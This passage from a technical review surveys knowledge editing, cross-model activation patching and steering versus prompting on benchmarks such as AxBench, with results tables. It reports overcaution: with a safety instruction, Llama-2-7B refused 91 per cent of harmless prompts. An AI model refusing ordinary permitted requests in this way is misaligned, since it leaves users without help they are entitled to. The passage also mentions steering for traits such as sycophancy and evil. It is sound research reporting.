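| FiNE | 68.3 | 86.5 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 79.8 | 92.3 |
| DECODE | 96.3 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 97.6 |

SERAC has the largest gap, but this is weak evidence about where a model stores facts, because SERAC uses a classifier to decide when a stored correction applies. FiNE is better evidence, and its gap ranges from 4 points in LLaVA to 18 in InstructBLIP. The published comparison does not separately score questions that identify the subject only by its image, so it shows the failure only for text.

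Plain fine-tuning passed both tests in all three models, but it badly damaged other answers. Fu and colleagues measured how similar the answers to unrelated questions were before and after the edit, on a scale where 100 means identical. In Qwen-VL, fine-tuning scored 0.7 on text questions and 7.0 on questions with images, compared with 68.5 and 93.9 for DECODE. As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, restricting the edit helped preserve the model's other behavior more than it helped change the fact.

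The two sets of neurons are also less independent than their small overlap suggests. When Fu and colleagues edited only the image neurons in InstructBLIP, using only image questions, the correction still worked for 86.7 per cent of text questions. That figure may be unreliable, because it is almost identical to the results for editing both sets in the opposite order. But LLaVA shows a similar effect: editing its text neurons gave 65.9 per cent success on text questions, and then editing its image neurons raised this to 94.5 per cent.

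## Copying a fine-tuned behaviour into the original model

The studies described so far mostly searched one model for components and then changed them. One can also start with a fine-tuned model and look for what the training changed. Full fine-tuning moves nearly every weight, usually by a small amount, so comparing the weights doesn't reveal which changes produce the new behaviour. If a few components produce most of it, training only those might have been enough. There is decent evidence that a few components can produce most of a fine-tuned change in behaviour, but much less evidence that they are the right ones to train.

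### Patching from one model into another

Cross-model activation patching runs the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same input and copies the activations of chosen components from the fine-tuned model into the original. This can work only if both models still represent the same information with the same directions, which is likely because the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the original.

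Prakash, Shaham and colleagues introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to explain why arithmetic training unexpectedly made Llama-7B better at recalling which object was in which box. They gave the model a list of seven boxes and their contents ("The apple is in Box F" and so on), followed by "Box F contains the". The original model named the right object 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Two versions trained on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, each scored 82 per cent.

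The researchers first used path patching to find 72 heads that perform this task in the original model. When they replaced every other head's output with its average, the model still scored 66 per cent. The same heads scored 73 and 72 per cent in the two arithmetic models, while random sets of heads scored almost zero. Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened an existing mechanism, though the fine-tuned models also used about a hundred more heads.

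Some of these heads detect the box's position in the list, others pass that position to the last token, and a final group uses it to find the object and copy its name. When Prakash and colleagues copied only the final group's activations from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B, Llama-7B became as accurate as that model. Copying activations from the heads that pass on the position improved accuracy less.

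But the final group's output is almost the answer itself, so it includes the benefit of every earlier improvement in the fine-tuned model. The experiment shows that the gain passes through these heads, but not that training changed them. The patched model is also a hybrid that no training produced, and *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) cautions that patching can mislead when it puts a model into states it would not normally reach.

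### Recovering a gain and learning it

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, used cross-model patching to test how many components carry the effect of full fine-tuning, and whether those components are good places to train. For a set S of components, the share of the gain that patching recovers is

recovery(S) = [score(original with S patched) − score(original)] / [score(fine-tuned) − score(original)]

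The score is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the reference answer, including the end-of-text marker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fine-tuning raised this score by 3.82. Patching five components raised it by 3.55, a recovery of 93 per cent.

Full fine-tuning changes every component, so how much of the behaviour is recovered by patching only those in S has to be measured. If fine-tuning had changed only the components in S, patching them would recover all of it, because each unchanged component would receive the same inputs as in the fine-tuned model and compute the same outputs. Adding up the effects of patching single components doesn't give the recovery from patching them together. If an early component acts only through a later one, patching either gives the same improvement, and the sum includes it twice. Asiaee therefore used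 single-component effects to rank the candidates, then patched the top few together.

Training needs something more. A patch takes its activations ready-made from the fine-tuned model, whereas a trained component has to produce them from what the original model supplies. Asiaee proves a bound that separates these two requirements:

loss(locally trained) ≤ loss(fine-tuned) + L(δ + ε)

Here δ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and the fine-tuned model, and ε measures how closely some permitted local change to the weights can imitate the patched model. L limits how quickly the loss can change with the output, and is √2 for the usual loss on logits. The proof uses the triangle inequality, by which the distance between the locally trained model and the fine-tuned one is at most the sum of their distances from the patched model.

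If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.6, for example, the bound allows an extra loss of about 0.99, nearly all of it because the local change imitates the patch badly. Choosing better components can reduce δ without making the patch easier to learn. The bound guarantees only a maximum extra loss, and training might reach a low loss in some other way, without imitating the patch. Asiaee did not measure δ or ε, so the experiments test patching and training separately.

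### Five components out of 408

The main experiments used Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. Asiaee fully fine-tuned it on 1,024 examples from each of three datasets, with three training runs per dataset. The datasets were MMLU, GSM8K with its worked solutions, and PubMedQA, which asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe" answers to biomedical questions.

| | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
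|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in log-probability per token | 1.21 | 3.82 | 8.38 |
| Recovered by the top 3 components (%) | 22 | 74 | 92 |
| Recovered by the top 5 (%) | 34 | 93 | 103 |
| Recovered by the top 16 (%) | 69 | 98 | 102 |
| Share of the gain from the end marker (%) | 6 | 89 | 62 |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | 2.0 | 22.7 | 40.4 |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | 3.5 | 23.9 | 54.1 |

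Recovery can exceed 100 per cent because the patched model sometimes scores slightly better than the fine-tuned one.

The high recovery on MMLU is little evidence of knowledge, because accuracy barely moved and stayed below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Most of the gain came from learning to stop after the answer. On the answer letter itself, the fine-tuned model's loss was 1.43, slightly worse than the 1.38 it would get by ignoring the question and giving each letter a probability equal to how often it is correct.

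PubMedQA has a similar problem. The fine-tuned model answered "yes" to 99.7 per cent of the test questions, after training on examples where about 93 per cent of the answers were "yes". Its accuracy rose to almost exactly the score for always answering "yes". The five components carry a short answer format, a tendency to stop generating text and a strong preference for "yes".

GSM8K is the better test because its answers average 98 tokens, so the end marker contributes little. The gain is also least concentrated on GSM8K. Part of that gain is still a matter of format, since 97 per cent of the fine-tuned model's solutions included the required symbol before the final number and none of the original model's did.

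The ranking finds components that matter for the score. Asiaee repeated the PubMedQA experiment once, with Pythia-1.4B. Patching the top five components recovered 94 per cent of the gain, compared with 4 per cent for five random ones. Patching the five whose activations had changed most made the score much worse. The original ranking had a flaw, in that it scored components in groups, but this mattered little. With exact scores for single components, the top five in the smaller model recovered 42, 97 and 98 per cent of the gain on GSM8K, MMLU and PubMedQA respectively.

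Asiaee also tested the search on a small transformer in which only three of the 16 heads had received the new training. Three other heads were decoys, whose activations changed greatly but with little effect on the output. Ranking heads by single patches identified the trained ones with an average overlap of 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for ranking them by the size of the change. A slower search that added the most helpful head at each step reached 0.80. Without the decoys, ranking by the size of the change identified the trained heads perfectly.

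More than one set of components can recover the gain from fine-tuning. On PubMedQA, patching all the attention heads recovered the whole gain, and so did patching all the MLP blocks alone. On GSM8K, the heads alone recovered 74 per cent of the gain, while the MLP blocks alone lowered the score by 1.6 times the gain. Patching both recovered the whole gain, so part of a fine-tuned mechanism can lower the score when the rest is missing.

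### Training the located layers

To test whether these locations are good places to train, Asiaee trained LoRA additions on 6, 12 or 18 of the model's 24 layers, at three ranks, with 256 examples. In each comparison, every method had the same number of trainable parameters, so LoRA on all the layers used a lower rank. The table shows the loss on test questions (lower is better), averaged over the nine settings and three runs.

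| Trained part | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.173 | 4.527 | 9.726 |
| Layers located by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random layers | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Layers whose weights changed most in full fine-tuning | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| Layers chosen by a probe | 1.299 | 0.733 | 1.222 |
| All layers | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |
| Whole model, full fine-tuning on 1,024 examples | 1.051 | 0.714 | 1.350 |

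On GSM8K, training the located layers gave the worst result of the five LoRA versions, and LoRA on all the layers beat it in every run. The difference between training located and random layers was about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with only three runs. On MMLU and PubMedQA, the located layers did slightly better than random ones in every run, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

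The test has a significant weakness because it didn't use the layers that patching had found most important. Asiaee chose the layers containing the highest-ranked heads, although MLP blocks filled three to five of the top five places when scored exactly. The choices also overlap heavily at the largest size, since any two sets of 18 layers out of 24 share at least 12.

Smaller sets avoid most of this overlap. Training one to three layers on MMLU or PubMedQA still showed no reliable difference between located and random layers, but Asiaee did not repeat this test on GSM8K. Training 18 high-ranked heads on PubMedQA gave an average loss of 1.01, compared with 1.29 for training the 18 layers that contained them. However, one of the three runs showed no difference, and there was no control with random heads.

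The procedure doesn't save computation at this scale. Ranking the components took 13 to 27 minutes on one graphics card, while training a LoRA addition took less than a minute. The ranking also requires a fully fine-tuned model. Asiaee compares the result with the finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it. The result also fits with pinpoint tuning, where training random heads worked well.

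### Where a signal passes and where training put it

Activation patching can point to the wrong component to train, because a component may only pass on a change made earlier in the model. Suppose fine-tuning changes a neuron in layer 3 so that it signals "write in capitals", and an unchanged head in layer 12 passes the signal on. Copying the head's activation into the original model transfers the behaviour, but copying the head's weights has no effect because they are the same in both models.

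Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared these two kinds of copying in three sizes of Llama, using the base model and the instruction-tuned version of each. The tasks included writing in capitals and avoiding commas. Because such instructions affect a whole reply, the researchers scored most patches internally, by how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer pointed in the direction that the instruction produces in the instruction-tuned model.

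On the capitals task, copying activations gave the highest scores to heads in the middle layers, while copying weights gave higher scores to neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the top heads greatly reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues traced the signal back from the top heads and found many of the same neurons. The other tasks showed a similar division between heads that route the signal and neurons that supply it, though the components differed.

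Asiaee's comparison might therefore have given a different result if it had used the weights that supply the signal. Sun and colleagues used their scores to merge models, so their results don't show whether training those neurons would work better than training others.

Their result also suggests reading other patching experiments more cautiously. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations one layer at a time from the instruction-trained Llama-3.2-1B into its base model. On 80 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the middle layers had the largest effect on the preference. Those layers may combine a signal that training created in other layers.

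The improvement from fine-tuning may lie outside the part of a model's representation that researchers understand. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's interpretable coordinates, which lie in "Fourier planes", into the original model raised its accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered 91 to 94 per cent of the fine-tuned model's total performance, which is a smaller share of the improvement over the original.

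### Choosing between the image and memory

A fine-tuned model can also be used to find an edit for the original. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing or Knowing?* with pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. They asked each question twice, once with the instruction "Consider only the image" and once with "Ignore the image". A model gets credit only if it follows both instructions, so one that gives the same answer each time scores zero.

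Six vision-language models averaged 14.7 per cent on this test. Failure to see the picture is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. In a separate test with pictures of animals that had the wrong number of legs, the researchers reconstructed the pictures from the final-layer image tokens of three models. People found the unusual leg count in 93 to 98 per cent of the reconstructions, although the models almost always answered wrongly.

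Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the six models with LoRA on 1,136 examples of one type, mostly about the surroundings and characteristics of objects. The average score rose to 52.7 per cent over five types of question, four of which were absent from the training. Scores improved greatly on questions about colour but barely on questions about weight.

To find the layers that make this choice, the researchers patched attention outputs between the two instructions inside each fine-tuned model. (The original models followed both instructions too rarely for this.) The important layers formed a band in the middle to upper part of every model. Li and colleagues learned a single direction u there and used it to edit the original model's residual stream h at the last token:

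h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

This is a simple form of the ReFT edit that uses a fixed amount c instead of a value computed from the input. One value of c makes the model follow the image, and another makes it answer from memory, so the model no longer needs an instruction.

The table gives average scores for the six models. The first score compares the probabilities of the two candidate answers, and the second requires the model to write the expected words.

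| Model | By probability (%) | By exact wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with instructions | 14.7 | 8.2 |
| Original, random direction | 5.9 | – |
| Original, learned direction | 37.7 | 17.9 |
| Fine-tuned, with instructions | 52.7 | 35.9 |

The edit achieves about 61 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning when measured by probability, but only 35 per cent when measured by exact wording. It may change the model's preference between two answers more easily than what the model writes. The random direction controls for the choice of direction, but not for the choice of layers.

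This is better evidence for a transferable edit than Asiaee's patches, because the finished edit consists of one vector and two numbers and can be applied without the fine-tuned model. But creating the edit still requires fine-tuning a model first, and the edited model is clearly worse than the fine-tuned one.

### Shifting concepts

In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) summarised the changes from fine-tuning as a set of average shifts. They fine-tuned three versions of LLaVA on image descriptions that emphasised places, colours or sentiments. They collected the original model's activations for one word, such as "dog", over many images and sorted these activations into 20 groups. The centre of each group represents a concept, such as dogs on a beach.

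For an image m, let aₘ be the activation in the original model and bₘ the activation in the fine-tuned model. The shift for a group of n images, and the shifted concept, are

Δ = (1/n) Σ (bₘ − aₘ)

u′ = u + αΔ

where u is the centre of the group and α is normally 1. To see whether the shifted concepts resembled those of the fine-tuned model, Khayatan and colleagues decoded both into words with the logit lens and counted how many words they shared. The shift increased the overlap for most concepts, but recovered the fine-tuned concepts only partly. It worked better when the images in a group had all moved in similar directions (a correlation of 0.65 for the colour version).

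The centre u is the average of the original activations in its group, so with α = 1 the shifted concept is the average of the fine-tuned activations for the same images. Recovery then depends mainly on whether the fine-tuned model groups the images in a similar way to the original model. The measure doesn't test whether adding Δ would make the original model write the fine-tuned model's captions.

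In a separate experiment, Khayatan and colleagues changed the style of captions by adding vectors computed from the original model's own captions. The number of captions that mentioned colours rose from 1,309 to 2,561, and the number that expressed a sentiment rose from 2 to 48. Because these vectors did not come from a fine-tuned model, the results do not show that adding a vector reproduces what fine-tuning taught.

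### Repairing a model that gives bad medical advice

Patching can also go the other way, from the original model into a fine-tuned one that has learned something harmful. An exploratory experiment posted online in 2026 tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with LoRA to give bad medical advice. The search covered 784 heads and 224 slices of the MLP blocks. It added components one at a time, keeping each only if it made medical answers safer without lowering a score on science questions too far. It stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

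A language model that did not know which method had produced which answer then judged the replies to 36 other medical questions.

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With 17 heads patched from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With three safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| With one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
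| With an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The harmful training had changed only matrices in the MLP blocks, so the 17 heads had the same weights in both models. Their activations differed only because they received different inputs. This shows that a component can control a fine-tuned behaviour even when training did not change its weights.

The choice of heads probably mattered. The chosen heads improved the score on a multiple-choice measure of safety by 8.0, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. They also moved the science score by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random components, so the effect was not confined to medicine. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100 per cent. The judge did not evaluate written answers produced with the random components.

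The same procedure on Llama-3.1-8B found 14 components and raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. This worked only after the limit on the science score was changed. Both results come from single runs on small sets of questions, and no medical experts checked the answers.

The patch requires running the original model alongside the harmful one, so it makes sense only if the fine-tuning also taught something worth keeping. Putting three safe answers in the prompt needs neither a second model nor access to activations. On 36 questions, the prompt produced 23 safe answers and the patch produced 27, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in unsafe answers was clearer, with 9 from the prompt and 1 from the patch.

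## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning across many concepts

Each experiment so far changed one behaviour or a few tasks, so the ranking of methods could depend on the behaviour. Researchers have compared steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream, with prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts. A good prompt beat most steering methods, as well as LoRA trained on a few dozen examples. The best trained edits now have a stronger effect than a prompt, but they damage the rest of the answer more.

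### Adding a direction at one layer

Steering changes the stream h at a chosen layer, usually at every token:

h′ = h + αw

Here w is the direction and α is the strength. The simplest way to find w is to take the difference in means. Researchers collect responses that show a property and responses that don't, run the model on both sets, and subtract the second set's average stream vector from the first's. If the averages are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 2), the difference is (2, 0, 0), which scaled to length one gives w = (1, 0, 0). With α = 4, the edit adds 4 to the first number of the stream vector at every token and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

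A steering vector specifies a layer and a direction, but not a particular head or neuron. The offsets LoFiT trains for single heads are a narrower edit of the same form.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering at two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic labels for features that sparse autoencoders found in Gemma's activations. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary responses to other instructions. Because different models wrote the two sets, the difference in mean activations between them may reflect writing style as well as the concept.

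The edited model then had to answer unrelated instructions while working the concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A fluent answer that clearly includes the concept but is only loosely related to the instruction gets an overall score of 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model can't do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the instruction. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others.

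The first column of the table shows how well each method detects a concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other columns show steering scores from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | Average over all layers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (the low-rank ReFT edit) | – | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
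| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.714 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best at three of the four layers and nearly tied with LoReFT at the other. Its lead was much larger in the 9-billion-parameter model, which probably follows instructions better. The result for full fine-tuning is less certain, because Wu and colleagues had the resources to test it on only 20 concepts in the smaller model. If anything, the choice of strength favoured steering, since prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to adjust.

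The probe results show again that a direction can detect a property well but produce it poorly. Probes were nearly the best detectors, but steering with them worked worse than steering with autoencoder features, which were poor detectors. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the autoencoder features that detected each concept best, their detection score rose to 0.917 and their steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

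*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) replicates the prompting result on Gemma-2-9B, reporting a score of 1.079 for its own prompts compared with the original 1.075. Its prompts averaged 93 tokens, which the model has to process with every request.

### Sparse autoencoders with better labels

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels could partly explain the weak results for sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They matched a feature to a tag if it was active on enough of the words in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts. They also favoured features with a visible effect on the output.

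With these labels, steering Gemma-2-9B scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA result on several sites, though still below prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on the new concepts, and it might have scored higher on them than on the original ones. Prompting did, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic labels. The experiment shows that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders, but not that they match LoRA.

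### Training an edit to imitate a prompt

A prompt also works by changing activations, since its tokens affect later ones through attention. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured this change by running a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracting the activations. The prompt changed activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering changes them equally at every token.

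Their method therefore lets the strength depend on the token:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(u · h + b) · w

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the edit leaves a token's activation unchanged if it doesn't match u. Training sets u, b and w to make the activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces. The table shows AxBench scores for edits to layer 20 alone and for edits to every layer.

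| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| One layer, trained, equal push | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One layer, trained, push varies by token | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| All layers, trained, equal push | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| All layers, trained, push varies by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The last of these edits beats prompting in both models. Most of its improvement over the difference in means comes from training the direction and editing every layer, while varying the push by token adds less. Because it changes every layer, this edit is not localised. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that its advantage over prompting came from including the concept more clearly, and that the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

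### Counting more side effects

AxBench's score includes only two side effects, relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, safety, social bias and truthfulness. The training data had 72 pairs of responses per concept, and both responses in a pair answered the same instruction, which removes one weakness of AxBench's training data.

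No activation edit both included the concept more strongly than prompting and kept average side effects as low. That average weights eleven measures equally, so someone who cares mainly about one of them could rank the methods differently. Some edits beat prompting on individual measures.

Part of the comparison covers 50 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The table shows changes from the unedited model on scales from 0 to 2.

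| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's edit, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's edit, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

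Among LoRA, LoReFT and the all-layer edit, a stronger effect came with a greater loss of relevance, so none of the three was better than another on both measures. Heyman and Vandeputte's single-layer edit had a weaker effect than LoRA and lost more relevance and fluency. The difference in means lost slightly less relevance than LoRA, but it had less than a third of LoRA's effect and lost much more fluency. However, Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer edits at layer 20, and a different layer might have worked better.

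They also tested instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most methods included the concept about as strongly as in English, but 11 of the 13 methods in the published comparison lost more relevance than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. With few training examples, the difference in means kept a relatively large share of its full effect, while LoRA and the all-layer edit needed more data.

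### Why a stronger push costs fluency

A steering vector does not carry out the task in the instruction. It adds the same thing to the stream whether the model is writing a noun, a comma or a line of code. Because later layers normalise the stream, a large addition also shrinks everything else. If w is perpendicular to h, normalisation leaves the original content at

1 / √(1 + (α/‖h‖)²)

of its usual size. An addition half as long as h leaves 89 per cent, and one twice as long leaves 45 per cent. Later layers may also receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

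Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering with prompting in Qwen2.5-7B on three personality traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). Prompting gave an average trait score of 71.6 out of 100. Steering with a difference-in-means vector averaged 74.8 when they adjusted the vector so that answers scored 80 out of 100 for coherence, but only 34.8 when the answers had to be as coherent as the prompted ones.

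In AxBench, relevance fell as steering strength increased for every steering method. The concept's presence kept rising with strength in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured the loss of relevance and fluency differently, by counting only concepts for which every method reached a minimum score on both. A minimum of 1.0 out of 2 excluded none of the 50 concepts. When the minimum was raised above 1.2, scores dropped sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest effects. At 1.7, no concept met the minimum for every method.

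### Truthfulness, bias and running time

Including a concept such as baseball is a different task from making a model more trustworthy. Si and colleagues ran eight methods that need no training on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of method:

- Prompts included a standard safety instruction and "intention analysis", which makes the model assess the user's intention before answering.
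- Activation edits included contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference in means, and spectral editing (SEA), which keeps the parts of an activation linked to good examples and removes those linked to bad ones.
- Output methods included ROSE, which runs the model a second time with a prompt that invites bad answers and lowers the scores of the words this run favours.

They also reviewed ProFS, an earlier weight edit that removes directions linked to toxic language from MLP output matrices, but did not test it.

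The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The truthfulness, bias and knowledge scores are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and usefulness is a judge's score out of 10 for written answers. Si and colleagues measured the time per answer on Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Truthfulness | Bias questions | Knowledge | Usefulness | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.7 | 83.7 | 45.4 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
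| Safety instruction | 36.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Intention analysis | 40.9 | 60.5 | 26.6 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| CAA against sycophancy | 33.5 | 80.6 | 45.4 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| SEA for truthfulness | 30.6 | 83.3 | 44.2 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| SEA against bias | 33.0 | 72.6 | 46.5 | 1.0 | 13.1 |
| ROSE | 44.8 | 68.6 | 28.5 | 7.8 | 19.3 |

These scores don't support Si and colleagues' conclusion that changing a model's internals is the better way to improve truthfulness. ROSE gave the highest share of truthful answers in all four models. The best prompt beat the best activation edit in three of them and was 0.1 points behind in the fourth. The case for changing internals is stronger for bias, where every prompt lowered accuracy in every model and an activation edit raised it slightly in three.

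The methods had different side effects. Prompts lowered scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and often made models refuse harmless requests. With the safety instruction, Llama-2-7B refused 91 per cent of a set of harmless prompts, up from 40 per cent. Activation edits mostly preserved multiple-choice scores but could ruin written answers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, using SEA to improve truthfulness lowered the usefulness score from 9.0 to 1.0, while accuracy on the multiple-choice bias questions stayed at 95 per cent.

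The running times are also misleading unless adjusted for answer length. A version of CAA aimed at refusals took 10.8 seconds per answer, 25 per cent more than the original model, but it also wrote 24 per cent more tokens, so its time per token was almost unchanged. ROSE took about twice as long per token because it runs the model twice.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

A task vector is the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the original. Adding it to the original strengthens what the training taught, and subtracting it weakens it. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, build a similar weight change from a steering vector, without fine-tuning. For a matrix W that writes to the stream, the edit is

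W′ = W + α s qᵀ, where q = Σᵢ sign(μ · vᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ

Here s is the steering vector scaled to length one, and μ is the average input to W. The vᵢ are perpendicular input directions from the singular value decomposition of W, and σᵢ is the factor by which W stretches each one. By construction, s qᵀ has the same sum of squared entries as W, so α sets the size of the edit relative to W. The experiments used values of α up to 0.05.

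For an input z, the edit adds α(q · z)s to the output, so the size and direction of the push depend on the input. The method guarantees the intended direction only for the average input. Suppose W stretches its two input directions by 3 and 1, and the average input μ is (2, −1). Then q = (3, −1) and q · μ = 7, which pushes the output in the intended direction. But an input of (−1, 1) gives −4, which pushes it in the opposite direction.

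Perin and colleagues first used the edit to induce the same three traits, then reversed its sign to suppress them while prompting the model to show them. The table gives the published scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three traits. Arithmetic is measured by accuracy on GSM8K, which was 77.1 per cent before editing.

| Method | Trait when induced | Arithmetic | Trait when suppressed | Arithmetic |
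|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.9 | 77.1 | 95.0 | 77.1 |
| Steering at one layer | 46.5 | 74.8 | 63.8 | 76.1 |
| Training-free task vector | 85.5 | 74.8 | 5.7 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuned task vector | 93.2 | 70.8 | 22.3 | 76.1 |
| Difference between two fine-tuned models | 92.3 | 62.7 | 9.9 | 51.7 |

The training-free edit is much stronger than steering and comes close to the fine-tuned ones, with less damage to arithmetic. It changed between 6 and 17 layers in this model, which could explain some of its advantage over steering at a single layer. But it also balanced trait and general knowledge better than steering when Perin and colleagues restricted both methods to layer 16.

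The study doesn't compare the edit with prompting, but the same data make this possible. Before suppression, the prompts alone produced an average trait score of 95.0 with a coherence of 90, while the training-free edit produced 85.5 with a coherence of 77. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit scored higher than the prompts (83.8 versus 71.5), again with lower coherence (82 versus 94). A weight edit may still be useful for suppression, where it has to work against a prompt.

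Perin and colleagues also compared places to edit in Llama. Editing the attention output matrices produced stronger traits and more coherent answers than editing the MLP output matrices, and editing both was not consistently better. This agrees with the earlier sycophancy experiment, in which offsets to selected heads worked and offsets to MLP blocks did not. However, Perin and colleagues used the layer ranges from their attention experiments for both kinds of edit, so MLP edits might work better in other layers. When they edited four adjacent layers at a time, edits to the middle layers had the strongest effect, and edits to early layers did the most damage to general knowledge.

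### Inputs on which an edit fails or reverses

An edit can raise the average score while lowering the score on some inputs. If it raises the score by 40 points on 80 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on 20 others, the average gain is 28 points.

Perin and colleagues found that most prompts gave similar trait scores when the average was near 0 or 100. Intermediate averages often came from a mix of prompts that reliably produced the trait and prompts that produced little or none of it. For example, when a fine-tuned task vector suppressed the evil trait in Qwen, the average score was 24.5 with a standard deviation of 34.2. The suppression probably worked almost completely on many prompts and hardly at all on some, so few answers were mildly evil.

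On other datasets, the edits sometimes had a small effect opposite to the one intended. Adding the sycophancy edit to Llama raised agreement with users' opinions on philosophy from 91.2 to 94.4 per cent, but lowered it on politics from 83.5 to 82.7 per cent. In Qwen, it also raised agreement on philosophy but lowered it on politics, from 80.1 to 78.4 per cent. These differences are small enough to be noise, but politics was also the exception when O'Brien and colleagues edited neurons to reduce sycophancy, and the reversal there was much larger.
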